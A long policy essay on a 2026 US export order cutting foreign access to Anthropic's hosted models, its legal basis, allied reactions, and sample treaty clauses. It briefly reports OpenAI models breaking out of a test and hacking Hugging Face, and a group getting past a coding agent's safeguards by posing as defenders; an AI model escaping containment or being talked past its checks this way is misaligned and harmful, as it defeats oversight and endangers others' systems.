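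Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether a government should control a model only when it adds to what adversaries can already do. Anthropic defended its model on this ground, arguing that other models could find the same flaws. The alternative is to control any model with a dangerous ability, even if adversaries can get that ability elsewhere. Hoefer thinks critics underrate this approach, since nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. He also expects officials to move towards it because it is easier to administer. But it would cover nearly every frontier model, and Commerce restricted only Anthropic's.

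Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, does such assessments. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested the safeguards Fable had before the order and those it had afterwards, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers disagreed with Lutnick, who had considered the safeguards inadequate.

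Kessler also said that no interagency review was necessary, because is-informed letters do not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. He may be right about the letters, but in his reported answers he did not address the notice process in section 4817. The word "dissemination" does not settle the legal question either, because it can describe both publishing a model's weights and answering a customer's question, which the law treats very differently.

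On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to powerful models, for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing. When a congressman later asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that the industry was now aware of this. The threat of export controls apparently now backs a voluntary scheme. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, argues that the Anthropic order amounted to the mandatory system that Trump had ruled out.

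### Did the letter cover ordinary users?

Lutnick's main sentence mentions exporting and transferring "the Mythos or Fable models" but not using them. The regulations he cited, listed in HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), contain the standard definitions of sending an item abroad and releasing it to a foreigner. A lawyer could have advised Anthropic that the letter covered only the weights, including access to them by foreign staff. On that advice, the company could have kept answering prompts from Berlin. It decided not to take the risk and described the order as a ban on "all access" by foreign nationals.

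The second letter makes it fairly clear that Commerce treated remote use as an export, whether or not the law supported this. Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for trusted partners "to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model", and he exempted their foreign employees from the licence requirement. An American company is not a foreign person, so the exemption mattered mainly for its foreign staff. They presumably used Mythos 5 over a network, so they needed an exemption only if that use counted as a deemed export. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also reads the exemption as dealing with this risk.

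*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that such an order might control. The difficulties in the table come from that analysis and those of Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review.

| What the government controls | Whose access would need a licence | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who work with them, and anyone abroad who would get a copy | Ordinary users never receive them |
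| Dangerous answers | Foreigners who would receive, for example, working attack code | Commerce must say which controlled items the answers help someone make or use |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had said that remote use exports nothing |

Controlling the weights has the firmest legal basis but would not have addressed the jailbreak. It would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them may have been needed to fix the problem.

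### Could Commerce have controlled the answers?

The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. Rozenshtein suggests that this could include answers that help someone build or use controlled hacking tools. The provider clearly releases an answer to the user, so this theory does not depend on the hardest question, which is whether remote use of a model is itself an export.

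But Commerce would have had to name the controlled items, and according to Mayer Brown, Lutnick did not. The theory also would not cover translations or recipes, which the public requests much more often than attack code. To stop all foreign use on this basis, the government would need to show that Fable's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, a point on which it and Anthropic disagreed. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has requested yet are only "potential access", which BIS does not count as a release.

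The theory would also create duties for users. The R Street Institute complains that under the order an American could still ask Fable a question and forward the answer to a foreigner. If dangerous answers were the controlled item, forwarding one would be an export, and the American would need a licence.

Distillation gives the government a different argument, because selling unlimited answers to a foreign laboratory that trains its own model on them may be nearly equivalent to releasing the model. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it, though Anthropic says officials never raised this concern.

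Harvard Law Review's reply concerns object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the readable source code. If giving someone a program is not a release despite that possibility, answering questions should not become one because distillation is possible. The comparison is even less favourable to Commerce than the essay suggests, because the engineer at least has the program, while a distiller never has the original model.

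### Could Commerce have listed the models?

BIS could also have put the models on its public list of controlled items. In January 2025, under President Biden, it created listing 4E091 for the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing that listing. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items, once it has worked out which technical features make a model dangerous.

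A listing would have applied the same criteria to every company and let developers know in advance whether they needed a licence. But it would not have covered remote use unless BIS also changed its definition of a release. A company would have needed a licence to send listed weights to Germany, but someone there could still have sent prompts to weights hosted in Virginia.

Harvard Law Review also mentions an exception for software that a company has distributed widely, which may create a dilemma for Commerce over Fable 5. Remote use was an export only if customers received the model, but in that case Anthropic had in effect distributed it to the general public, and the exception might apply. Commerce could answer that an account the company can cancel at any time is not distribution, but it would then have to explain why the same account is a release. The exception would not apply to Mythos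 5, which only selected partners could use.

The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, but sanctions law is not clearly a better fit for hosted models. The main sanctions statute protects "informational materials" from such controls, and a chatbot's answers are arguably informational. Sanctions law also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its platform on Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued the government over the order on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Lutnick lifted the order a week later, which would have left a judge little to strike down, and there was no public sign of a ruling by December. Anthropic, the company best placed to challenge the order, chose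 to negotiate.

### The November rule on remote access

On 15 November BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips, and the rule took effect four days later. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around its restrictions this way.

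Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a data centre abroad already has the chips and starts selling that much computing power to such customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train or supply models for customers in those countries.

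The rule does not stop a German ministry from using Claude. Unlike the June order, it applies to chips that have been physically exported and limits what their holders may do with them. It does not seem to cover a model running in Virginia on chips that never left the United States. Even so, WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory power for all of the rule, because the agency had been asking Congress for a law on remote access. Those doubts apply more strongly to the June letter, since the models never left their provider's servers.

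BIS also claims that its chip restrictions have covered these rentals since 2023, although it did not say so plainly at the time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that companies had been breaking a rule they could not see. BIS could similarly claim that its rules had covered hosted models all along, but it has not done so publicly.

The same rule deleted the listing for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So by the start of December, US export law had no specific listing for model weights and no published rule treating remote use of a hosted model as an export. The government could still send another letter. The November rule also adds a new kind of is-informed letter, but only for chips and related equipment.

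### Is Washington inconsistent about bombs and models?

On 30 June, the day the order ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The comparison is awkward for the US government, which maintains that it has not transferred a bomb it stores in Belgium, since it keeps control of the weapon. Anthropic also kept control of Fable 5, as it showed by switching the model off within hours, yet the government treated a foreigner's use of it as an export.

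Legally, the two positions do not conflict, because one is an interpretation of a treaty and the other of a domestic statute. The NPT does not define "transfer," so the United States must argue for its reading under rules that bind all the parties. Congress and the Commerce Department can define "export" for their own purposes, and they have defined it broadly enough to cover a company that ships a machine to its own factory abroad. If the same definition applied to nuclear weapons, flying a bomb to Kleine Brogel would also be an export.

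The consequences also differ, because the NPT bans transfers outright and no government can license one, whereas calling something an export only lets the US government decide whether to permit it. Washington can therefore define "export" broadly with little downside, but an equally broad definition of "transfer" would make nuclear sharing illegal.

Whether the reasoning behind the two positions conflicts depends on what Commerce thought it was controlling. If Commerce was controlling dangerous answers, there is no conflict, because the user receives the attack code and keeps it, whereas the Belgian government receives nothing from a bomb in a locked vault. If Commerce was controlling use itself, there is a partial conflict. Commerce would then be saying that someone can receive a thing by using it while its owner keeps full control, and NATO's case for stationing the bombs relies heavily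 on the owner's control. But Belgium does not use the bombs in peacetime. The nearest equivalent to using the model is a Belgian pilot's wartime flight, and in its 1967 interpretations the United States did not claim that nothing would be transferred then, only that the treaty would no longer be binding.

Opponents of nuclear sharing could still quote the June letter in a speech, but it would be poor legal evidence because a letter to a software company does not show how anyone applies the NPT. The order was also brief, and its legal basis was doubtful even under American law.

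The United States interprets "transfer" narrowly, which lets it keep bombs in allied countries, and "export" broadly, which lets it stop people in those countries from using American models. These positions have more in common as policy than as law, since both leave the decision with Washington. An ally should therefore not assume that the United States will treat the ally's access to a hosted model as it treats stationed bombs.

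## What protects a state that depends on a model another state can switch off?

NATO offers its non-nuclear members four things instead of their own nuclear weapons. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in some allied countries, pilots from some allies would drop them, almost every ally has a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, and the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 commits all members to help any member that is attacked. Governments that depend on hosted models have partial equivalents of the bombs and the pilots' role. They have no seat where Washington decides on access, and nobody has promised to keep the models running.

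The bombs at Kleine Brogel reassure Belgium partly because American soldiers live beside them. Flying the bombs home would be a visible political decision, and the other allies would argue about it. An American company's data centre in Belgium offers much less reassurance, because staff at the company's head office could cut off Belgian users while the building stayed open. A centre that trained new models would be a bigger commitment. Australia is one of a handful of countries Anthropic is considering for its second training location, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, a partly automated digest of press reports. Washington could still cut off a country where leading American companies train their models, but it would probably think harder first.

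The AI arrangement is more generous on delivery, since a user state works with the model every day and a Belgian pilot can only practise delivering a nuclear bomb. It also includes joint training. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre, where participants built AI agents for cyber operations with the company's tools. But the United States needs allied aircraft for part of its nuclear plan, so an ally that refused to fly would weaken that plan, while a user state that stopped using a model would only cost the provider some revenue.

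Hosted models come with no counterpart to NATO's treaty guarantee. Since Sputnik, allies have feared that the United States would fail to act when they needed it, while users of hosted models need it not to switch the models off. That promise should be easier to keep, since it puts no American city at risk, but the United States would also lose much less by breaking it.

### Who can use the strongest models

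Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find flaws in their own software. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The announcement does not name the countries, but The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many people rely on, so being an ally does not entitle a government to a place.

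Getting a place could take months. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 on 2 June, which cannot be quite right because Anthropic released that model a week later. On 1 July, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was still looking forward to more talks with Anthropic about access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. ENISA was testing the model by 10 September, as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA may have had a place in the June group without yet meeting the conditions.

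OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, for what it calls trusted defenders. NATO's communications agency uses OpenAI's cyber models to protect the alliance's networks, and has processed up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) in a month. ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland also have access to such models, and Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak. In September OpenAI said the public version of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, would refuse advanced cyber requests and only a small group of testers would get its full cyber functions. OpenAI's account of its work with NATO does not mention Astra, so it is unclear whether the alliance has those functions.

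The US government gets access before all these users because developers offer it early access under the executive order of 2 June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, explains that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers and that officials preview them before any "trusted partner". Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute in Washington, writes that the order "requires" early access. RUSI calls it voluntary, which is formally correct, though it puts the word in quotation marks.

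In the summer of 2026, the US administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and the company began with a small group of approved partners. American organisations also came first when the Commerce Department eased the order against Anthropic in late June, as The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported. An allied agency is therefore often third in line for access, behind US officials and American firms, and it cannot read the criteria for approval.

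The EU's AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office published powers to request information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. RUSI contrasts this with the American threshold, which outsiders cannot see. But these powers would not help a European ministry keep using a model after Washington had withdrawn it.

### How allies reacted

Fried reports that France's official advisory council on AI called the June suspension "the materialization of the kill switch". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, came closer to asking for a planning group. He told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" of controlling such technologies, so that all would apply similar standards without having them imposed. The EU had a delegation in the United States to settle the scope of a technology dialogue, which officials expected to cover frontier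 models. Regnier added that the EU's own laws were not up for negotiation.

Some American politicians agreed with the allies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said the administration should not have withheld Mythos from the other members of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the order ended. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, citing Politico's reporting from before the meeting, says allies were frustrated about access but the summit would barely discuss it. An official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former NATO cyber policy leader, said allies avoid formal talks on subjects where they lack consensus, and she predicted informal conversations instead. The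 State Department's cyber bureau planned to send nobody. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to go partly to assure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to models.

In the 1960s, similar unease led the United States to propose a committee on nuclear planning. There is no public sign that NATO has created a similar committee for AI models. The main new forum, Pax Silica, is a US-led group on AI supply chains outside NATO. The EU and several European governments joined it in late June, while Washington was restricting their access to models. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and notes the criticism that the group is non-binding and centred on the United States.

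On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and Australia, signed a declaration in San Francisco, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". The rest is about protecting technology and infrastructure from theft, illicit transfer and hostile control. The signatories agreed to set up working groups but did not promise to consult one another before cutting off a partner.

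No EU member signed. A few days earlier, EU governments had objected to vague definitions and to risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). A government that refuses to give up its AI rules may find it harder to get a promise of access.

### Plans for independent models

EU leaders held their first summit discussion of AI strategy in Dublin on 13 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) linked the discussion to alarm over the June cut-off. The preparatory note listed Europe's dependence on outside suppliers for computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and software, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

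Money is a serious obstacle to technological sovereignty. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU was mobilising about €30 billion for seven "gigafactories", or very large AI computing centres. She put the investment needed for technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the gigafactory plan was stalling as the leaders met. The leaders agreed to discuss AI again in February 2027.

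On 30 November the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a report that gives Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The report counts 59 advanced models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, including Britain, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. Snabe wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity to rise from under 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030, but he advises the EU to build on its strengths in industry and science rather than concentrate only on the largest models. That may make economic sense, but it could leave European factories running on American models.

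Two days later President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, met eight European companies in Paris. Macron had posted the day before that Europeans did not want merely to consume other people's innovations (Enikos.gr, *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς*, 2026). Mistral, the French company that leads Europe in AI models, and ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker, agreed to expand Europe's computing capacity. Macron said the timelines and budgets were still undecided (UNN, *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China*). In Britain, companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI doubts that such projects will necessarily bring real independence.

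Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think a mid-sized country cannot do this alone. In their post for Uppsala University, they argue that Sweden can adopt foreign models and accept dependence, or limit its use of AI and fall behind economically and militarily. They propose that several "bridge powers" train frontier models together, starting with a small group that shares the costs and the main decisions. Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while other members might provide larger computing centres. Data centres in different countries would work on the same training run, a method called distributed training.

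Europe has roughly a tenth of America's operational AI computing capacity, and pooling what it has would not produce more chips. Nobody has yet shown that the newest distributed methods work at the scale of the largest models.

The proposed partnership "would guarantee its members access to its own models", but the proposal does not explain how. If the finished model ran in one member's data centres, the other members would have swapped one provider state for another, though probably a friendlier one. If every member held a copy of the weights, nobody could cut a member off or stop it from misusing its copy. The planners of the Multilateral Force faced a similar problem with jointly crewed missiles, and solved it by leaving the American president a veto. A partnership of equals would need a different solution, perhaps encrypted weights that several members would have to unlock together.

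The proposal's second purpose is to give members of the partnership a say in how the developer trains and tests its models, which users of a hosted model lack and a guarantee of access would not provide. In support, it cites the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This is a fair argument, though the proposal acknowledges that a multinational developer would not automatically be careful.

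### Would reliable access stop states building their own?

West Germany is the best example for NATO's claim that reassured allies do not build their own bombs, but it was also under Soviet and American pressure, and the NPT eventually bound it. Britain and France built bombs as NATO members. Most other allies never tried to, whether or not they hosted American bombs, so it is hard to tell how much the American bombs added to NATO's defense guarantee.

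For AI, reliable access would remove one motive for building a national model, the fear of a cut-off. Other motives would remain, because a national model is legal, can earn money and may work better in local languages. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, appeared in February 2026, four months before the order. RUSI lists other models in South-East Asia, Africa, India and the Middle East.

The European plans are weak evidence that the cut-off changed Europe's course. Macron's post and the published summaries of Snabe's report are mostly about growth and Europe falling behind the United States and China. The June order strengthened the case for these projects, but Europe would have had reasons to pursue most of them anyway.

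The comparison also assumes that the states could build what they are giving up. West Germany had the industry and scientists to make a bomb. Few user states could train a frontier model today, so we can infer little about whether they feel reassured from the fact that they haven't trained one.

There is also no bargain like the one in the NPT. Germany gave up the right to a bomb under Article II, but no user state has promised not to build models in return for access. The US government does not seem to want such a promise. Trump told Axios that Europeans were "losing their way entrepreneurially", and his administration has criticised Europe for lacking a strong AI industry. If Washington does not fear allied models, it has less reason to offer a guarantee to prevent them.

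Open models weaken the comparison with nuclear sharing further. A government that doubts its access to American models can download Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, whereas governments that doubted American protection in 1965 had no such easy way to get a bomb. According to RUSI, Qwen models are the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national programme builds on them. Once a government has the weights, neither Alibaba nor Beijing can switch them off, although they could withhold the next version.

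RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards open models. This forecast is plausible, but RUSI gives no figures on how many users switched after June. In the best-documented European response, agencies adopted American models while EU leaders discussed how to depend less on their suppliers. ENISA took up Mythos 5 within three months of the order, and NATO's agency became a heavy user of OpenAI's models. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had decided to work with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells AI to governments, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits what the European agencies have done.

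A state can easily use an American model for difficult work and a domestic or open one for the rest, whereas a non-nuclear state cannot lawfully add a small bomb of its own to an American guarantee. Reliable access to American models would therefore probably lead governments to spend less on alternatives, especially in cybersecurity, where the best closed models are still ahead, but it is unlikely to persuade many of them to go without one.

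### Consultation, pledges and fallbacks

The US military has refused to accept a similar dependence. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company declined to let the Pentagon use its Claude model for every lawful military purpose. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before applied to an American company. Fried explains that a military may see a supplier as an operational weakness if it can suspend support during a crisis. Anthropic sued, and by April one federal court had blocked the designation while another had sided with the government for the time being. An allied government faces the same risk from the company, and also the risk that Washington will cut off its access. It cannot sue or threaten Washington as easily.

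Consultation would be the easiest protection to arrange. The Nuclear Planning Group cannot overrule the US president, but its members discuss plans before a crisis. A similar group for models could discuss what kind of flaw justifies a cut-off and which allied services should be spared. RUSI wants several countries to use the same published criteria for triggering a review and deciding who is a trusted partner. Allies could then at least anticipate a restriction and argue against it. RUSI concedes that standards bodies are often slower than governments, and proposes agreeing on minimum rules first.

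Microsoft has promised Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. That promise could help in a long dispute, but Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours and restored it within three weeks, and few lawsuits finish that quickly. The June cut-off also affected Americans, but Anthropic can now collect citizenship data, so the next one might affect only foreign users.

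Using more than one provider helps if a single company fails or falls out with Washington. The EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Anthropic's Mythos. NATO's agency intends to "evaluate competing solutions", its head, Dylan Browne, said in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and the administration restricted models from both within a month. To protect itself against Washington, a state needs a provider outside the United States or an open model on its own machines.

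The harm from a cut-off also depends on what the state uses the model for. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, and the fixes are now public. Poland's cyber response team used them to find six in the operating system of MikroTik's routers, which the manufacturer has repaired. Those repairs would stay in place whatever Washington ordered, so losing the model for three weeks would only delay the search for more flaws. A hospital that sends every patient's referral letter to a hosted model would have to stop doing so the same night, with no replacement ready unless it had already tested a weaker model on its own servers.

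## How could an AI treaty clause deal with hosted models?

A government can arrange a backup provider or ask for consultation without a treaty. But if states negotiate a treaty on AI models, they will have to decide whether foreigners may use a model without receiving its weights. Published proposals mostly cover chips and training, and one of the most detailed drafts barely addresses this question.

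### What the published proposals cover

Belfield comes closest to explaining how an AI treaty clause could deal with hosted models. His "NPT for AI" restricts chips, but the same paper proposes a project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together, and describes two ways to share the results. In the first, people in every member country would send requests to the project's own servers through an API. Belfield thinks this option carries less risk of theft and misuse. In the second, the project would send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country, which would adapt the model and run its own API for local users. Members may prefer the second option because a model runs faster and more efficiently close to its users.

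He compares the licensed route to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors check that nobody diverts the uranium, and an international AI agency would similarly check that licensees had not copied the model or retrained it to do dangerous things. The comparison makes the licensed route look safer than it is. Nobody can make a bomb from low-enriched uranium without enriching it further, and a power station uses it up. A licensee, however, would hold the finished model, and a secret copy would work as well as the original.

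Under a clause copied from the NPT, offering a model through an API would be lawful on the permissive reading, but sending its weights to a licensee would be a transfer to a "recipient", even if inspectors watched closely. Belfield's project would need an express exception.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, and monitor all but the smallest clusters of AI chips. Existing models could keep running.

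The draft's commentary quotes the NPT's ban on transfer in full as a precedent, but the draft's own fifteen articles contain no such ban for model weights and no rule on foreign use of hosted models. Article VI restricts the transfer of chips, but the twenty terms defined in Article II do not include "transfer", "control" or "access".

Article XIII, on testing, has the closest operative wording: "Parties will not gain access to AI models they did not train", except when the model's owner grants it. This bars a government from using the coalition's tests to gain access to a rival's model. The owner, usually a company, decides on any other access.

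Article I also denies "such access" to states outside the agreement. In context, the phrase seems to mean access to supervised AI activities and chips. The commentary on Article VI supports this narrow reading, because it treats cutting non-parties off from "accessing AI models via APIs" as a further step the coalition could take if necessary.

Article VIII is more useful for hosted models. It forbids parties from assisting banned AI research and lists ways of assisting, including "hosting", teaching and "providing controlled tools or chips". In the commentary's example, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each of the three states would have to stop its own part. A provider state whose hosted model did banned research for a foreign laboratory would probably be in breach. The list makes this much clearer than the NPT's phrase "in any way to assist"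 does.

Scher and colleagues focus on training because they want to stop dangerous models before anyone makes them. If a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, they write, governments would also have to control its use, and those controls would be more invasive.

Other drafts have similar aims. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence. Its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". They expect the work to be divided among several treaties, so a separate one on access to models would fit their plan.

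### Four clauses and one ministry

Suppose a European state's interior ministry has an account with an American provider. Its staff ask a hosted model to search the ministry's software for flaws, write code proving that each flaw is real, and write a fix. Other countries run the same software, so the proof code would also work against them, which is why the treaty lists the model.

The sample clauses below are illustrations written for this comparison and do not come from any published draft. The simplest copies the NPT and leaves hosted use unstated:

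> Each provider state undertakes not to transfer listed models, or control over them, directly or indirectly, to any recipient whatsoever.

The ministry could keep its account under the permissive reading, as in the earlier table of arrangements. A critic could argue that a service with relaxed filters gives the ministry indirect control, and the clause would not settle the dispute. The clause also does not cover the proof code, which the ministry receives and keeps.

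The US government would probably like this clause, because it could keep allowing or cutting off foreign use as it chose. Providers would face no new duties. Allies that already have access might sign without much thought. States without access would object that the wording hides a privilege for America's friends, much as India did in Geneva.

The copied clause would be the easiest for negotiators to agree on, because each could keep their own reading. But if a dispute over its meaning lasted as long as the NPT's, a listed model would be obsolete long before the dispute ended.

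A more careful clause would permit hosted use on conditions:

> Using a listed model over a network is not a transfer if the provider keeps the weights on servers it runs in the provider state, logs every request, and can refuse any request or end access without the user's help.

The ministry's account meets all three conditions, and an air-gapped copy would fail them. But the conditions cover control, not purpose, so a ministry that used the proof code to break into a neighbour's network would still meet them. Drafters could add a promise by user states not to do this, and the logs would provide some evidence if a state broke it.

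The ministry would have good reason to dislike the logs, because they would amount to a list of unrepaired flaws in its networks, held by a foreign company within reach of American courts and intelligence agencies. The provider could screen each request as it arrived, then encrypt the record so that opening it took both the provider's key and the ministry's. That would protect the ministry, but the provider could no longer search old requests for an attacker who had split a job into innocent-looking pieces.

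Allies would also notice that the last condition writes the kill switch into the treaty. They could accept that the provider must be able to end access while limiting when it may do so:

> Before ending a user state's access, the provider state gives its reasons and thirty days' notice, unless it is stopping a use that breaches this treaty.

European governments would probably favour the conditional clause with this addition, while Washington would prefer the clause without the addition. China would object for a different reason. Chinese companies have spread their models largely by publishing the weights, and a published model cannot meet any of the conditions.

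Governments that regard some abilities as too dangerous to share could ban access to them:

> No provider state permits anyone outside its territory to use a hosted model to find or exploit flaws in software.

The sample refers to territory because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in June. The ministry would lose the service it wanted. Banning only attacks would not help much, because the provider would have to know who owned the software. The group that misused Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 got past that check by claiming to be defenders. The flaws that the EU's and Poland's cyber agencies found with OpenAI's models would have stayed hidden for longer.

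Security agencies in the provider state might support the ban because they would keep the ability for themselves, and governments that have no access might support it because they fear becoming targets. Allies, providers and software companies with foreign customers would oppose it. The ministry could also turn to an open model, which would not have the provider's filters and logs.

A list of abilities is at least more practical for limiting access than for limiting training. Scher and colleagues limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. A hosted model already exists, so testers can measure its abilities. The list would need frequent changes, and a procedure in their draft could help. The head of its technical body can make urgent changes to the thresholds and research limits immediately, but these lapse after thirty days unless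 the governing council approves them. A ban would suit abilities with little defensive use, such as help with making nerve agents, better than abilities such as finding software flaws.

The remaining choice is to treat servers on foreign soil as a separate case:

> A provider may keep a listed model's weights on servers in a user state only if it alone holds the keys, the servers stop unless it renews their licence each week, and inspectors may visit at any time. A user state that seizes the servers has acquired the model.

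The ministry would gain a service that kept details of its networks inside the country and did not depend on undersea cables. The clause's last sentence would rule out the argument that a state acquires nothing by seizing encrypted weights it cannot yet run. The weekly licence would leave the provider with some control, but until somebody builds self-expiring chips, only software could enforce the licence, and a determined government might defeat the software.

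European governments that want their data stored at home and the companies that sell them data centres would favour this clause. American security officials would worry about seizure. Any state that takes the position Mexico took on nuclear stationing would object to the weights being there at all. Belfield's licensees would fail the test because they would hold the keys. Drafters who wanted to allow them would do better to call the arrangement a licensed transfer.

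The conditional clause for servers at home and the separate clause for servers abroad work well together because they permit most of what the ministry needs and each condition is at least partly verifiable.

### Drafting lessons from the nuclear record

The United States published its reading of the NPT only after 56 states had signed. An AI treaty could instead have an annex of worked examples, including one like the ministry's account, and could require governments to file their own interpretations some months before signature. An annex that every party accepted would count in interpreting the treaty, unlike a letter from one government to its allies.

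Moscow would not endorse a text that openly allowed NATO's arrangements, and Washington would not sign one that prohibited them, so stating plainly in an annex whether they were allowed might have prevented the NPT. That is a serious argument for vagueness when the disputed practice is rare. But foreign governments use hosted models every day, so a vague clause in an AI treaty would cause disputes as soon as it took effect.

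The drafters should also define "control", for example like this:

> "Control" means the ability to run, copy or alter a listed model even when the provider is trying to prevent it.

The definition avoids the problem of standing permission because the provider does not have to approve each request, as long as it can stop the next one. A ministry with an air-gapped copy that needs no renewal would have control, while one with an ordinary account would not. The definition also settles the dual-key question, since a user state whose key could only block the model would not have control. Under a weekly licence, the user state might gain control for up to a week if it cut the provider off from the servers, and negotiators would have to decide whether to tolerate that.

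The United States has argued that the NPT lapses in a general war. An AI treaty could rule out a similar argument with one sentence: "This treaty binds in peace and in armed conflict." The hard case is a ministry under attack that has lost its connection to the provider and asks for a copy of the model. An emergency rule could let the provider relax its filters or give the ministry more computing power, but not hand over the weights.

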